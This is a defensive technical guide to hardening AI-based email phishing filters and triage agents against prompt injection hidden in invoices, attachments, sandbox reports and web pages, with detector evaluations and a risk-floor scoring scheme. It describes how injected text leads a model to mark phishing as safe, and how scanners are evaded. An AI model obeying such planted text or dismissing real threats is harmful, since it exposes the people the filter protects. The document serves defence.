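| Declared type | PDF | The attacker |
| Contents | HTML with a script and a form | The defender's software |

A web page attached to an email but labeled as a PDF is a strong warning sign, because a legitimate billing system has no reason to mislabel it that way. The label "general data" is not suspicious, since some legitimate software uses it for every attachment.

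Software should check an attachment's name as a sequence of characters, because the displayed name can mislead. Veit and colleagues describe names so long that the mail program cuts off the ending, and invisible characters that reverse part of the name on the screen. In their list of double endings, they assume that the attacker wants the recipient to run a program. A rule based on that list would flag names that end in a program type, such as .exe, but would miss Invoice_4471.pdf.html.

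That omission matters because HTML was the most common malicious file type in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft found these shares among the malicious files it detected:

| File type | Share |
| --- | --- |
| HTML | 38% |
| PDF | 27% |
| Word document | 9% |
| SVG image | 8% |
| ZIP or GZIP archive | 6% |
| All others | 12% |

About 95% of the attacks with malicious files were attempts to steal passwords, either through a link in the file or through a fake login page that the file displayed. Only 4% to 6% delivered conventional malware. An antivirus engine that looks for harmful programs may therefore find nothing in an HTML attachment, because a fake login page doesn't have to contain a harmful program.

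A company that never receives legitimate HTML invoices could hold every HTML attachment from outside. The table covers only malicious files, so it can't be used to estimate how many legitimate emails this would delay. Attackers also change formats quickly. SecurityBrief reports that, in phishing behind a CAPTCHA, HTML attachments were the most common method in January 2026, SVG files in February and PDFs in March. A rule against one file type can reduce attacks for a while, but other file types still need to be inspected.

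### What the file contains

Once the software knows the type, it can open the file's structure and look for parts that can act or lead elsewhere:

- Scripts, which HTML, SVG and PDF files can all contain.
- Macros, small programs inside Office documents.
- Links and forms, whose addresses go through the link checks.
- Other files, such as documents in an archive or an email attached to an email.

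The form in Invoice_4471.pdf.html sends its data to pay-review.example. This connects the attachment to the link in the body, and neither leads to the supplier's domain.

A scanner needs a limit on how many levels of nested files it opens, because an attacker can pack archives inside archives until the scanner runs out of time or memory. If the limit is five levels and a file has six, the scanner should record that it did not check the sixth instead of reporting that it found no threat.

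Legitimate files can also contain scripts and macros. A company might receive spreadsheets with macros from its accountant every month. Comparing a new spreadsheet with the accountant's past files works better than applying a general rule about macros, although a compromised account could still send a harmful file.

### Known files

A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single character produces a different one. Software can compare an attachment's hash with those of known malicious files in a fraction of a second, and a match is close to conclusive evidence that the attachment is malicious.

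If an attachment's hash doesn't match any known malicious file, that is only weak evidence that the attachment is safe, because attackers can easily change the file. In a tax-themed campaign in early 2026, Microsoft found that the attacker had put each recipient's name in the attached document and each recipient's email address in the link behind its QR code. If 1,000 people received such a document, each copy would have a different hash, so identifying one would not help the other 999 recipients.

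Comparing structure instead of exact contents could help. Ousat and colleagues found 276 phishing kits with the same structure as another kit but different appearance or wording. However, they compared code that runs on the attacker's server. A scanner that visits the page or opens an attachment doesn't receive that code, so it would have to find similarities in what the server sends.

### Opening the file in a sandbox

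A sandbox's record depends on the type of file. For a Word document, it might include the programs that started, the files that changed and the servers the machine contacted. For an HTML file, the important parts are the page it displays and the addresses it contacts.

In the Harbour Tools case, the sandbox opens Invoice_4471.pdf.html in a browser. The page shows a blurred invoice and a prompt for the clerk's email password. The sandbox can type an invented password and record that the page sends it to pay-review.example. This record is direct evidence of how the file behaves, and the hidden passage in the email has no effect on it.

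Sandboxes have the same weakness as link scanners, because a file can behave differently when it detects a sandbox. A script might wait ten minutes before it acts, or do nothing until someone moves the mouse. It might also download its harmful part from a server that blocks the sandbox's network address. A clean result therefore shows only that the file did nothing harmful under those conditions during the test.

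A sandbox can also miss an attack if its software is more up to date than the company's computers. The false Booking.com invoice exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2022, so a fully updated sandbox might have recorded nothing malicious while an unpatched computer in the accounts department remained at risk. Defenders can reduce this problem by using a sandbox that resembles the company's most vulnerable computers.

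### Password-protected files

If software can't open a file, the correct result is "not checked". Some tools report only the threats they find, so an unreadable file and a harmless file both produce an empty list. A program that treats an empty list as a clean result will then deliver the unreadable file.

Password protection is common in honest email, especially for payroll and medical documents, so a company may not be able to reject it entirely. The software can still find out a few things:

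1. It records that the file is encrypted and what type of file it is. Ordinary ZIP encryption leaves the names of the files inside readable, so the software may be able to see that an "invoice" archive contains a script.
2. It tries the passwords it can find. Barracuda's October 2026 sample gave the password in the body of the email, as a sender must do somewhere if the recipient is to open the file. An email of 200 words has about 200 candidates, which software can test quickly.
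3. If one works, the software checks the contents like any other attachment.
4. If none works, the file stays unknown. The company can hold it and ask the sender, through a contact already on file, to deliver it another way.

A language model can safely suggest passwords for a password-protected attachment, because software tests each suggestion on the file. If injected text leads the model to suggest the wrong password, the file stays locked and its result remains "not checked". The model shouldn't be able to change that result just because the email describes the file as a confidential payslip.

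A defender can use the EICAR file, a harmless file that antivirus programs deliberately detect as malware, to test how an email security system handles attachments it can't open. The defender puts the file in a password-protected archive and emails it to a test mailbox without giving the password. If the report comes back as "clean", the system is treating files it couldn't check as safe.

### Where injected text can return

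These checks are no longer independent once a language model reads their results, because the attacker wrote the linked page, the attached document and much of the text in a sandbox report. Any of these can contain injected text, as the second file did in the Booking.com attack that SC Media described.

The sandbox report is the easiest to trust by mistake, because the defender's own software produced it. But it contains text the attacker wrote alongside the sandbox's own observations. A report on Invoice_4471.pdf.html might include the page title, file name, on-screen text and full web address. If the attacker's title describes the page as an approved security exercise, a triage agent could mistake that claim for the sandbox's finding.

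The remedy is to store the measured facts separately from both the attacker's text and the model's interpretation. Code fills in the facts, and the model can't change them:

| Question | Fact measured by software | Possible interpretation by a misled model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where does the link end? | pay-review.example | The supplier's new payment portal |
| What type of file is it? | HTML | A secure invoice document |
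| What does the form collect? | A password, sent to pay-review.example | A routine identity check |
| Did the software open every file? | Yes | No concerns |

Each fact about a link or attachment should be as short as possible. The registrable domain omits words that an attacker can add elsewhere in an address, and a file type chosen from a fixed list can't contain an injected sentence. If an analyst or a model needs the page's title or the full address, the system can provide it in a separate field reserved for text the attacker controls.

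Storing a measurement separately can't correct it if the attacker has influenced it through cloaking. If pay-review.example showed the scanner an error page, the scanner would accurately record "page not found", but the clerk might see a different page. The record should include the time, network address and browser profile of each visit so that an analyst can repeat the visit under different conditions.

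## Cleaning the input and detecting injected text

Storing measured facts separately stops the model from changing them, but the model must still read the attacker's text to judge or summarise an email. Several defences can limit the effect of that text. Software cleans the message before the model sees it, and a detector looks for likely injections. The prompt then marks the email as untrusted data, and a final check accepts the model's answer only if it has the right format.

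Microsoft divides defences into deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails, and probabilistic ones, which only make an attack less likely to succeed. Removing invisible characters is deterministic because the model never receives them. Detecting an injection is probabilistic, and Microsoft describes deterministic detection as an open research challenge.

### Normalising the characters

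Normalisation converts different ways of writing the same text into a single form. For an email, the software could work in this order:

1. Decode the body and attachments, including encoded passages inside other encoded passages, up to a fixed limit.
2. Convert HTML character codes and unusual letter forms into ordinary letters. Unicode has a standard conversion for this, called NFKC, but it leaves a Cyrillic letter that looks like an English one unchanged, so lookalike letters need a separate table.
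3. Remove tag characters and other invisible characters, except in the flags, emoji and scripts that need them.
4. Record the type, number and position of the removed characters, and any words they spelled.

Deleting the characters without recording them protects the model but loses a strong sign of an attack. Suppose the hidden passage in the Harbour Tools invoice consists of 300 tag characters. Once the software removes them, the model receives a fairly ordinary invoice. But honest suppliers have no reason to send sentences in tag characters, so code can raise the risk score from the record alone, without anyone interpreting the passage.

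The decoded words should go to analysts and the injection detector, not into the prompt of the model that gives the verdict. Otherwise the cleaning step would give that model the injected text in a more readable form.

Normalisation can also go too far. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues corrected misspellings and separated joined words before a classifier read the text, so "apayment" became "a payment". They report 94.26% accuracy and an F1 score of 84.39% on 26,949 emails. The F1 score combines the share of phishing caught with the share of phishing verdicts that are correct. If both figures come from the same model, it caught about 93% of the phishing but also flagged about 5.5% of the legitimate emails. The legitimate emails dated from 2001 and 2002 and the phishing from 2015 onwards, so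 the classifier may partly have learned to tell old emails from new ones.

The cleaning in that study also replaced links and email addresses with placeholders and removed numbers. This may help a model that classifies emails by wording alone, but it removes the lookalike domain and the amount on an invoice. A spelling corrector with the supplier's name in its dictionary could also change harbourtoo1s to harbourtools. The software should therefore extract domains, links and amounts from the original message and clean only a copy.

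### Comparing the raw and rendered message

Normalisation doesn't find text hidden with styling, because the characters are ordinary. Software can find this text by opening the message in an isolated browser and working out the final size, colour, transparency and position of each piece of text. It then compares the visible text with everything in the raw message.

| Text | Example in an invoice | What the software does with it |
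| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible | The request for payment | Gives it to the model |
| Hidden for a recognised reason | A preview line that repeats the subject | Leaves it out, with no effect on the risk score |
| Hidden for no recognised reason | The passage describing the invoice as routine | Leaves it out, keeps it as evidence and sends it to the injection detector |

The share of hidden text is a poor test by itself. In Gibney's injected email, 47% of the characters were hidden, but a legitimate email with separate layouts for phones and computers could also hide about half of its text. A better test is how much of the hidden text appears nowhere in the visible version. A hidden phone layout repeats the visible words almost exactly, while the hidden passage in the Harbour Tools invoice contains content that the visible text doesn't.

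The comparison depends on the display settings. Some mail programs change an email's colours in dark mode, which can reveal pale text or hide dark text. Rendering each message at two widths and in both colour modes would catch more of these cases, but it takes four times as many renderings. A company could limit the extra renderings to emails from unfamiliar senders.

### Detecting likely injections

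An injection detector estimates whether a passage is meant to influence an AI system. The simplest detectors search for typical phrases. Others use a trained classifier, such as Prompt Shields, which Microsoft trained on known injection techniques in several languages and continues to update. Developers who use Prompt Shields have to decide how their application responds to a detection, so only logging the result gives no protection.

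Microsoft has also developed TaskTracker, which examines a model's internal activity, rather than the text, as the model reads. This could reveal that the model has started to follow a different task. However, a company that uses a model through a vendor's service normally can't see that activity.

In *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on documents from two question-answering datasets, using 900 samples from each. They added instructions written for phishing, advertising and propaganda. Small general-purpose models and existing open-source detectors struggled to find the instructions. Detectors the researchers trained specifically for indirect injection did much better.

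These trained detectors rarely flagged clean documents similar to their training data, but did flag clean documents from elsewhere. This matters for email because ordinary business messages often contain instructions, such as requests to pay by Friday or reply with a purchase order number. A detector has to distinguish these from instructions meant for software, so a defender should test it on the company's own mail.

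Even a detector with a low false positive rate can raise mostly false alarms when injected text is rare. Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails, 20 of which contain injected text. A detector that catches 90% of the injections and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other emails would raise 18 correct alerts and about 100 false ones.

Chen and colleagues also tested two ways to remove an injection while keeping the rest of the document. One checks each sentence separately and deletes those it flags. The other uses a model trained to find where the injected passage starts and ends. Neither method removed every injection. Checking each sentence worked better overall, but the trained model was better at removing injections from the end of a document, where attacks were most effective.

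Removing injected text is more useful for an assistant than for a filter. An assistant may still have to summarise the rest of the email, and it should tell the reader that it left something out. A filter has less need for a cleaned message, because an invoice that contains instructions for an AI system is already suspicious.

### Microsoft's protection for email

Microsoft's injection detector for email, which entered public preview in July 2026, examines messages before delivery. According to O365Reports, it reads the subject, the HTML and its styling, hidden text, and quoted or forwarded messages, and normalises encoded passages before analysing them. It then combines an LLM's classification with Defender's other email signals.

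Microsoft turns the feature on by default for organisations with Defender for Office 365 Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5. The high-confidence phishing verdict sends a flagged email to quarantine, which by default deletes it permanently after 15 days. A genuine invoice could be lost this way if the detector makes a mistake and no administrator reviews it. According to O365Reports, administrators can find these emails by filtering for "Prompt Injection Protection" in Threat Explorer, Microsoft's investigation tool. They can report false positives to Microsoft and, if necessary, add exceptions to an allow list.

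Microsoft last updated the release schedule on September 2, 2026, and searches found no later notice confirming that the general release finished in early October as planned. Microsoft's *AI-powered email and collaboration security* lists prompt injection among the email attacks the product helps prevent, but that would also be true if the detection were still in preview. An administrator can check whether the detection name appears in their own organisation's reports, though its absence might only mean that nothing has triggered it.

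Neither Microsoft's notice nor O365Reports gives a detection rate or a false positive rate for the feature. Microsoft claims 99.9998% accuracy for a different Defender feature, the language AI that identifies phishing messages, but that figure does not cover injected text.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a separate rule that prevents Copilot from using external email in its answers. The rule also covers email already in the mailbox, and organisations without Plan 2 can use it. It doesn't have to recognise an injection, so a well-written false statement can't get around it. The drawback is that Copilot can't use genuine invoices from outside the company either.

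Copilot can read a shared mailbox if the user has access to it, so text in an email to the accounts department's shared address could affect several people's assistants. Office 365 for IT Pros concludes that shared mailboxes that receive external email should have Plan 2 licences.

### Google's equivalents

Google's closest published equivalents act later, when an AI system processes the email. Google says Gemini in Workspace may warn the user about malicious content, leave that content out of its answer, or decline to use any of the content. One malicious email may therefore prevent a user from getting a summary of several emails.

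Developers who build their own email tools can use Model Armor, a Google Cloud service that screens prompts and responses. On October 9, the *Model Armor release notes* (2026) announced better detection of injections in Workspace content, including emails. The notes claim higher accuracy and fewer false positives but give no figures. The improvement is available only through the service's US and EU multi-region endpoints.

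An email padded with extra text can exceed Model Armor's limits. Since August 2026, Model Armor has screened up to 65,536 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), or about 262,000 characters, for injection. It scans only the first 256 web addresses. According to an entry from September 2025, it automatically skips files and text larger than 4 MB. An application should record skipped content as "not checked".

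Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says a company can't solve injection once and move on. Microsoft similarly advises developers to assume some injections will get through and design their systems to contain them.

### What detectors miss and wrongly flag

Most detectors look for instructions, and neither a false claim about a billing provider nor newsletter padding has to contain one.

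People sometimes email real examples of injected text for legitimate reasons. A clerk may forward the Harbour Tools invoice to the security team, or an analyst may send a sample to a vendor. Since Microsoft's detector scans forwarded content, it might quarantine the clerk's report before an analyst sees it. A company can reduce this risk with a separate reporting mailbox that is exempt from automatic quarantine and that AI assistants can't read. Analysts should open its messages only in an isolated environment.

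Limiting a detector exception to one authenticated sender and one receiving mailbox is safer than basing it on an email's wording. Model Armor has a preview feature that lets developers reduce false positives with lists of words and phrases. If a developer used it to exempt emails that mention security training, an attacker could use the training pretext to evade the detector as well as mislead the classifier.

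Defences that work against a fixed set of attacks can also fail when attackers adapt to them.

### Marking the email as untrusted data

Whatever text remains after cleaning and detection goes into the model's prompt. Microsoft's Spotlighting technique marks this text so that the model can more easily distinguish it from instructions. Microsoft describes three versions:

| Version | What the software does | Main drawback |
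| --- | --- | --- |
| Delimiting | Puts a random marker before and after the email | The email itself looks unchanged to the model |
| Datamarking | Adds a special symbol throughout the email | The symbols lengthen the text and may make it harder to read |
| Encoding | Converts the whole email into a code that the model can read | A weaker model may decode it incorrectly |

In each version, the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. The software should generate a new random marker for every email, because an attacker who knew the marker could write a fake end marker and put more text after it, where it would look like part of the defender's prompt.

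Spotlighting still doesn't work every time, and it addresses only part of the problem, because a model can correctly treat the invoice's claim about a billing provider as data rather than as an instruction and still rely on it as true.

The prompt should therefore give the facts from the independent checks separately, outside the marked text. For the Harbour Tools invoice, it could contain these fields:

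| Field | Value | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authenticated sender domain | harbourtools-billing.example | Receiving server |
| Supplier's domain on file | harbourtools.example | Supplier record |
| Link destination | pay-review.example | Link check |
| Attachment type | HTML | File check |
| Unexplained hidden text | Yes | Comparison of raw and rendered text |
| Message | The visible text, between random markers | Sender |

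These fields put the two domains side by side, so the model doesn't have to find them in the email. They also indicate that the email contained hidden text, without passing that text to the model. The model's verdict may still disregard these fields or treat them as harmless, so the separate record is necessary.

### Accepting only valid answers

The software should accept an answer from the model only if it fits a fixed format. For an email classifier, the format might have a verdict from a short list, a risk score from 0 to 100 and up to three reasons from another list. The software would then reject an answer with a missing field, an extra field or a non-numeric score such as "low". It should also reject contradictory answers, such as a "safe" verdict with a risk score of 95.

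Software can repair small errors, such as a missing bracket, if the repair doesn't change the meaning. It should never fill in a missing verdict. Many AI services can also force a model's output into a given format, which prevents most formatting errors but not refusals or answers that stop halfway.

A list of possible reasons is safer than free text because the attacker can't use it to pass a message to the next program. If analysts need a written explanation, the system can store it separately and display it as plain text.

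This check can't detect a wrong answer in the right format. If the false billing claim misleads the model, a verdict of "safe" with a score of 10 still passes. Format checks are therefore most useful against text that disrupts the analysis.

### InjectDefuser

InjectDefuser, which Koide and colleagues developed for phishing websites, combines several of these defences. It has three parts:

- **Prompt hardening** puts the page's HTML between markers with unpredictable identifiers and splits the web address into its components. It also tells the model to ignore instructions in the page, including changes of role or output format, and not to trust claims that the page is for research or training.
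- **Allowlist retrieval** looks for a brand name in the page's title and some of its metadata. It then finds the brand's legitimate domains in a database and adds them to the prompt.
- **Output validation** checks the answer's fields and data types. It repairs minor errors and treats serious ones as possible signs of manipulation.

The allowlist is optional and depends on a complete, current database. It would help with a fake Microsoft page, but a public list of brands probably wouldn't include Harbour Tools. A company's own supplier records would work better for invoices. The brand search also relies on text the attacker wrote, so a misleading title could make it return the wrong domains or none.

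The prompt includes an instruction to answer "unknown" when there isn't enough evidence, but the verdict field accepts only true or false. An email filter shouldn't copy this mismatch. Adding an "unknown" value to the field would prevent a justified "unknown" from causing a format error.

Koide and colleagues tested InjectDefuser on the same 2,000 imitation pages and 225 variants of real pages they used to test the ordinary prompts. To measure false positives, they used 250 legitimate websites from the least popular tenth of a list of a million.

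| Model | Attack success, imitation pages | Attack success, real pages | False positives, simple prompt | False positives, InjectDefuser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.3% | 8.9% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 26.1% | 25.8% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.7% | 48.0% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 20.4% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

InjectDefuser had a lower attack success rate than both ordinary prompts for every model in both tests. The improvement was greatest for GPT-5, which failed on only 5 of the 2,000 imitation pages (0.3%). But it failed on about 20 of the 225 real-page variants, so 0.3% is too optimistic as a general estimate. Llama still failed on most of the imitation pages, so the same defence can protect one model much less than another.

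Gemma's improvement came with many more false alarms. With InjectDefuser, it flagged 63 of the 250 legitimate websites, so part of its resistance may come from flagging more websites of every kind. The other three models improved without such a large increase in false alarms. GPT-5's false positive counts with and without InjectDefuser differ by a single website, which is too little to show that InjectDefuser made it more accurate.

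These results are for the three parts together, so they don't show how much each part contributed. They probably also understate the value of output validation, because answers with an invalid format count as successes for the attacker, even though a filter could hold those messages for review.

With GPT-5, analyzing a website took an average of 14.65 seconds, including 3.08 seconds for InjectDefuser's own processing. InjectDefuser also added at least 573 tokens to the prompt, which cost about $0.00072. At those rates, 10,000 messages a day would cost about $7 more and need 8.6 hours of extra processing, which several machines could share. Email might take less time because many messages are shorter than a web page, but Koide and colleagues tested only websites.

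## Combining the checks into a verdict

A correctly formatted answer from the model can still be wrong, so the system needs a rule for weighing it against the independent checks. In the Harbour Tools case, the checks found a lookalike domain and a form that sends a password to pay-review.example. If the hidden passage has caused the model to label the invoice as routine, the verdict depends on how the software combines that label with the findings from the checks.

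### Three designs

Some systems give the model everything, including the check results, and use its answer as the verdict. Others calculate separate scores and add or average them. A system with a risk floor uses the independent checks to set a minimum score, which the model may raise but not lower.

In this hypothetical comparison, the checks give the invoice a score of 0.9, and the filter quarantines anything that scores 0.8 or higher. Injected text lowers the model's score from 0.9 to 0.22.

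| Design | Final score without injected text | Final score with injected text | Result with injected text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model weighs everything | 0.90 | 0.22 | Delivered |
| Average of the model and the checks | 0.90 | 0.56 | Delivered |
| Risk floor | 0.90 | 0.90 | Quarantined |

A good model that weighs everything can combine weak signals that no fixed rule covers, but a single misreading then overrides every other check. Tom Gould of the consulting firm West Monroe told IT Brew that "AI shouldn't be the only thing deciding whether something is safe."

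Averaging limits the damage, but here the score still falls below the threshold, just as it did when harmless passages diluted the invoice.

The mail server Stalwart has an optional feature that uses a language model's answer to adjust the spam score. According to Stalwart's *LLM classifier*, an answer of "unsolicited" with high confidence adds 3 points by default, and "legitimate" with high confidence subtracts 3. Injected text that changes the first answer to the second therefore lowers the total by 6 points. An administrator could halve this effect by setting the score for "legitimate" to 0. The attacker could then still remove the points the model would have added, but couldn't use the model to cancel points from other checks.

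### How the risk floor works

The formula for the final score is:

R = max(m, f)

Here, m is the model's risk score, f is the floor set by the independent checks, and R is the final score. For the invoice, m = 0.22 and f = 0.9, so R = 0.9.

R is the larger of m and f, so it is at least f whatever the model outputs. Even if injected text lowers m to 0, R stays at 0.9.

This guarantee fails if the model can influence f, for example by choosing which links to open. Even when the guarantee holds, f can be wrong, because a phishing page that hides from the scanner can produce a low floor without any injected text.

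Malware researchers use a similar principle. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes two ways to build a detector that attackers can't easily evade. One uses only features that are hard for the attacker to change. The other uses features that the attacker can only increase, together with a monotone classifier, whose score never falls when a feature increases.

The second approach helps in choosing what goes into f. An attacker could defeat a floor based on the share of links that go to unfamiliar domains by adding harmless links to the email. A floor based on the number of links to unfamiliar domains would still hold, because the harmless links don't change that number.

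Taking the highest of several scores doesn't help if the attacker can lower them all. *More Is Never Less* (2026) points out that earlier detectors that score segments of text separately have this weakness, because words added to a segment can still lower its score. The floor should therefore be based on measured facts about the sender, links and files, not on scores for segments of text.

A short list of rules is enough to set f. The software uses the highest value that applies:

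| Finding | Floor (invented values) |
| --- | --- |
| The attachment matches a known malicious file | 1.0 |
| The email uses a known supplier's name and leads to a password form on an unrecorded domain | 0.9 |
| The email uses a known supplier's name but comes from an unrecorded domain | 0.6 |
| The software could not check a link or attachment | 0.5 |
| None of these | 0 |

A company should test such values on its own past mail before they affect delivery.

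The open-source spam filter Rspamd can already set a minimum action, rather than a minimum score, for chosen findings. An option in its *Force Actions module* applies that action unless the message's total score calls for a stronger one.

Microsoft quarantines malware and high-confidence phishing even if the organisation has put the sender on an allow list. This stops an administrator's exception from weakening the verdict, but injected text might still weaken it, because language models may contribute to the high-confidence verdict. The protection applies only when an organisation's incoming mail goes directly to Microsoft 365. If another company's filter receives the mail first, some exceptions can still let high-confidence phishing through.

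### What the floor costs

Since R is never below m, adding a floor can't make the filter miss an email that the model alone would have caught, but it does cause more false alarms.

Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails, of which 1,000 are phishing. The floor catches 90% of the phishing and wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate mail:

- 1,000 × 90% = 900 correct flags
- 99,000 × 0.5% = 495 false flags

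About 35% of the flagged emails are legitimate, even though the false positive rate is only 0.5%. If the company deleted everything the floor flagged, it would lose 495 legitimate emails, probably including some invoices.

The findings also differ in strength. Suppose the strongest rules, such as a match to a known malicious file, account for 700 of the correct flags and 15 of the false ones. Quarantining those 715 emails automatically is reasonable. The other 680 flagged emails consist of 200 phishing emails and 480 legitimate ones, so an analyst should review them. At two minutes each, the review would take about 23 hours.

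The benefit depends on how well the attacks work. Suppose all 1,000 phishing emails contain injected text that makes the model miss 40% of them. Without a floor, 400 get through. With the floor, only the 100 emails it doesn't catch can get through, and if the model misses 40% of those, 40 do. The real number could well be higher, because an email with little for the checks to find may also be harder for the model to recognise.

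Making an entire detector monotone can lower its detection rate. *More Is Never Less* cites an earlier detector for malicious Windows programs whose detection rate fell by about 13%, which its developers regarded as a trade-off for security. A risk floor avoids that loss because the model can still raise the score.

An email awaiting review should be in quarantine, not the junk folder, because Microsoft's data indicates that people are 30 times more likely to click a malicious link in a junk message than in a quarantined one. If an analyst finds that the floor was wrong, any exception should be narrow and temporary. Microsoft's allow entries for domains, addresses, files and links last 30 days by default, after which Microsoft removes or extends them. Its entries for spoofed senders never expire by default, so administrators have to review those.

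### A request with no link or attachment

The floor offers little protection when the checks find nothing suspicious. Suppose an attacker takes over a real Harbour Tools account and replies to an existing conversation, asking the clerk to send future payments to a different bank. Every sender check passes and there is no link or attachment to check, so f could be 0. If the model would rate the request at 0.85, but a false explanation for the change lowers that to 0.3, R is also 0.3 and the email reaches the clerk.

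Such fraud is a form of business email compromise, in which the attacker poses as a colleague or business partner or takes over their account. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million of these attacks in the first quarter of 2026, most of them low-effort, generic outreach messages. The count doesn't show how many came from compromised accounts.

The checks can still find something when an email comes from a compromised account. The document-sharing campaign that Scholten and Filar described also used compromised business accounts, but its link redirected to a malicious domain. Microsoft (2025) found another campaign that used a small business's account, and those emails had an SVG attachment with a misleading name. In both cases, a link or file could have raised f.

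A bank account number that doesn't match the supplier's record can also raise f, but the attacker could first ask whether the clerk can update the details, and send the number only after the clerk replies. The phone call to the supplier is therefore still necessary, even when R is 0.

### Microsoft's tag-character campaign

The 2026 phishing campaign that split finance words with invisible tag characters supports using several layers of protection. Microsoft's search for these characters matched about 21,000 messages on February 8, more than 1.3 million on February 9 and over 2.3 million on February 11. About 96% of the volume came from the campaign, which ran almost entirely on weekdays. The high volumes lasted until May 15.

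The messages Microsoft sampled contained no instructions to AI, so the campaign doesn't show how a filter performs against prompt injection. But layers that did not depend on detecting the tag characters flagged over 99% of the messages.

This is Microsoft's figure for its own product. However, Microsoft found the messages by searching for the characters, not by looking at what its filter had caught, so the sample should include messages the filter missed, which vendors' samples often leave out.

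The figure is still weak evidence about a risk floor in particular, because some of those layers were machine-learning models that read the message. Even a miss rate just under 1% could leave almost 23,000 of 2.3 million messages unflagged by those layers in one day.

The campaign also shows why f should draw on more than one kind of check. The marketing platform that sent the emails replaced their links with addresses on its own tracking domains, so a check that stopped at the first domain would have found a legitimate company. The attacker used tag characters only in the middle of the campaign, so a rule based on those characters alone would have covered only part of it.

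### Missing and malformed verdicts

If the model gives no usable answer, m has no value. If the software substitutes 0, R equals f. The invoice would still score 0.9, but an email with a floor of 0.1 would be delivered.

A safer rule is to treat the missing score as high enough for review. If review starts at 0.5, the formula becomes R = max(0.5, f). The system could apply it in this order:

1. Retry once, using only the visible text.
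2. If the second answer is also missing or malformed, apply the formula and send the email to an analyst.
3. If an independent check didn't finish, set f to at least 0.5, even if the model considers the email safe.
4. If many unrelated emails fail together, treat it as a fault in the service. Hold new mail for a short time, then use the independent checks with a stricter threshold until the model works again.

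Sending a harmless test email through the system every few minutes can help distinguish a general fault from an attack. If the model processes the test email but fails twice on the same invoice, something in the invoice is probably causing the failure.

Stalwart ignores a model's answer if the category or confidence is not on its accepted list. An ignored answer presumably adds nothing to the score, so injected text that garbles an "unsolicited" answer would lower the score by 3 points. Administrators of such systems should check whether an ignored answer leaves a record that another rule can use.

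According to Microsoft's *MC1440701* (2026), administrators can choose to quarantine emails with password-protected attachments that Defender for Office 365 can't scan. The setting is off by default, and its worldwide rollout was due in August 2026. A recipient can release an eligible message by entering the attachment's password, which lets Defender scan the file first. Security administrators can release the message without the password, so they need another way to confirm that the file is safe.

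In 2023, Microsoft retired an older setting for attachment scans that timed out or failed, explaining in its *Safe Attachments policy* notice that such failures had become much rarer. But a low failure rate in ordinary mail is weak evidence of what happens when an attacker causes failures on purpose, so defenders still have to test for deliberate failures.

### Disagreement between checks

The risk floor settles some disagreements automatically, but the reason for a disagreement can affect what an analyst should do next:

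| Model's score | Independent checks | Action | What to investigate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Strong warning | Quarantine | Injected text, or an error in the check |
| High | No warning | Quarantine and review | A compromised account, or an error by the model |
| Low | Two link scans show different pages | Review | A page that hides from scanners |
| Missing | No warning | Review | Text that disrupts the analysis |

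Cases with a low model score and a strong warning are especially useful to record. A sudden increase in these cases could mean that attackers have found injected text that works on the model, even though the floor is still stopping the emails.

A company might compare answers from several language models, as Rspamd's plugin can do. If most models agree, the plugin uses the majority's most extreme score; otherwise, it marks the message as uncertain. Suppose three models give an attack email spam probabilities of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.95. With the default settings, the first two count as votes for legitimate mail, so the plugin uses 0.05. The one model that detected the attack has no effect on the result, but for security, its score should at least lead to a review.

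Several models may also agree because the same injected text misled all of them. The plugin has an option, off by default, that uses the language model's verdicts to train Rspamd's statistical filter. If it is on, a misled model could train the filter to classify similar phishing emails as legitimate. Later agreement between the model and the filter would then provide little extra evidence.

### Automatic closing of reported emails

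When a clerk reports an email that the filter delivered, the filter may have made a mistake. In the third quarter of 2025, Cloudflare received an average of 965 user reports a day about phishing emails that were disguised as sales outreach and that its system had labelled clean. The average fell to 769 in the fourth quarter as Cloudflare improved its models. A model similar to the one that missed an email shouldn't be able to dismiss the report by itself.

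Another Microsoft feature uses the triage agent's findings to look for similar threats, according to Da Gama Henriquez and Shaikh. If injected text misleads the agent about one email, that search may miss copies in other mailboxes.

A company can let software close a report automatically only when all these conditions are met:

- The model has returned a valid answer that the email is harmless.
- Every independent check has finished, and f is below the review threshold.
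- The message has no unexplained hidden text.
- The email doesn't ask for money, a password or a change to payment or contact details.

Ordinary code can search the email for payment terms and account numbers, and the clerk can indicate on the reporting form whether it contains a payment-related request. If either the search or the clerk's answer points to such a request, the report stays open. This rule covers emails from a compromised supplier account, which the other checks may miss.

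In the earlier example, the agent dismissed 4 real threats along with 920 harmless reports. Suppose these conditions keep 3 of the threats and 90 of the harmless reports open. Analysts then have 93 more emails to read, which takes less than five hours at three minutes each. The agent still closes 831 reports, about 90% as many as before, but only 1 of them is a real threat. Analysts should also recheck a random sample of the closed reports.

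Microsoft says that when analysts correct its agent's decisions, the agent turns approved feedback into a lesson and uses it as evidence when it judges similar emails. Suppose an analyst believes the false claim in the Harbour Tools invoice and approves a lesson that harbourtools-billing.example is the supplier's billing provider. The agent could then accept the attacker's later invoices without any new injected text. Analysts should confirm such claims with the supplier before approving a lesson. A security administrator can reject a lesson that turns out to be wrong.

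### A paired test

A company can test whether injected text changes its verdicts by sending the same email through its system with and without that text. The test should cover the whole system, because testing the model alone leaves out the parser, the independent checks and the final rule.

1. Choose phishing samples that the filter normally catches. Include some with scores just above the threshold, where a small drop would change the verdict. Replace dangerous links and files with harmless copies on a domain the company controls.
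2. Make three versions of each email: the original, one with injected text, and a control with the same amount of neutral text in the same place. The control shows whether a change comes from the content of the injected text or just from adding text.
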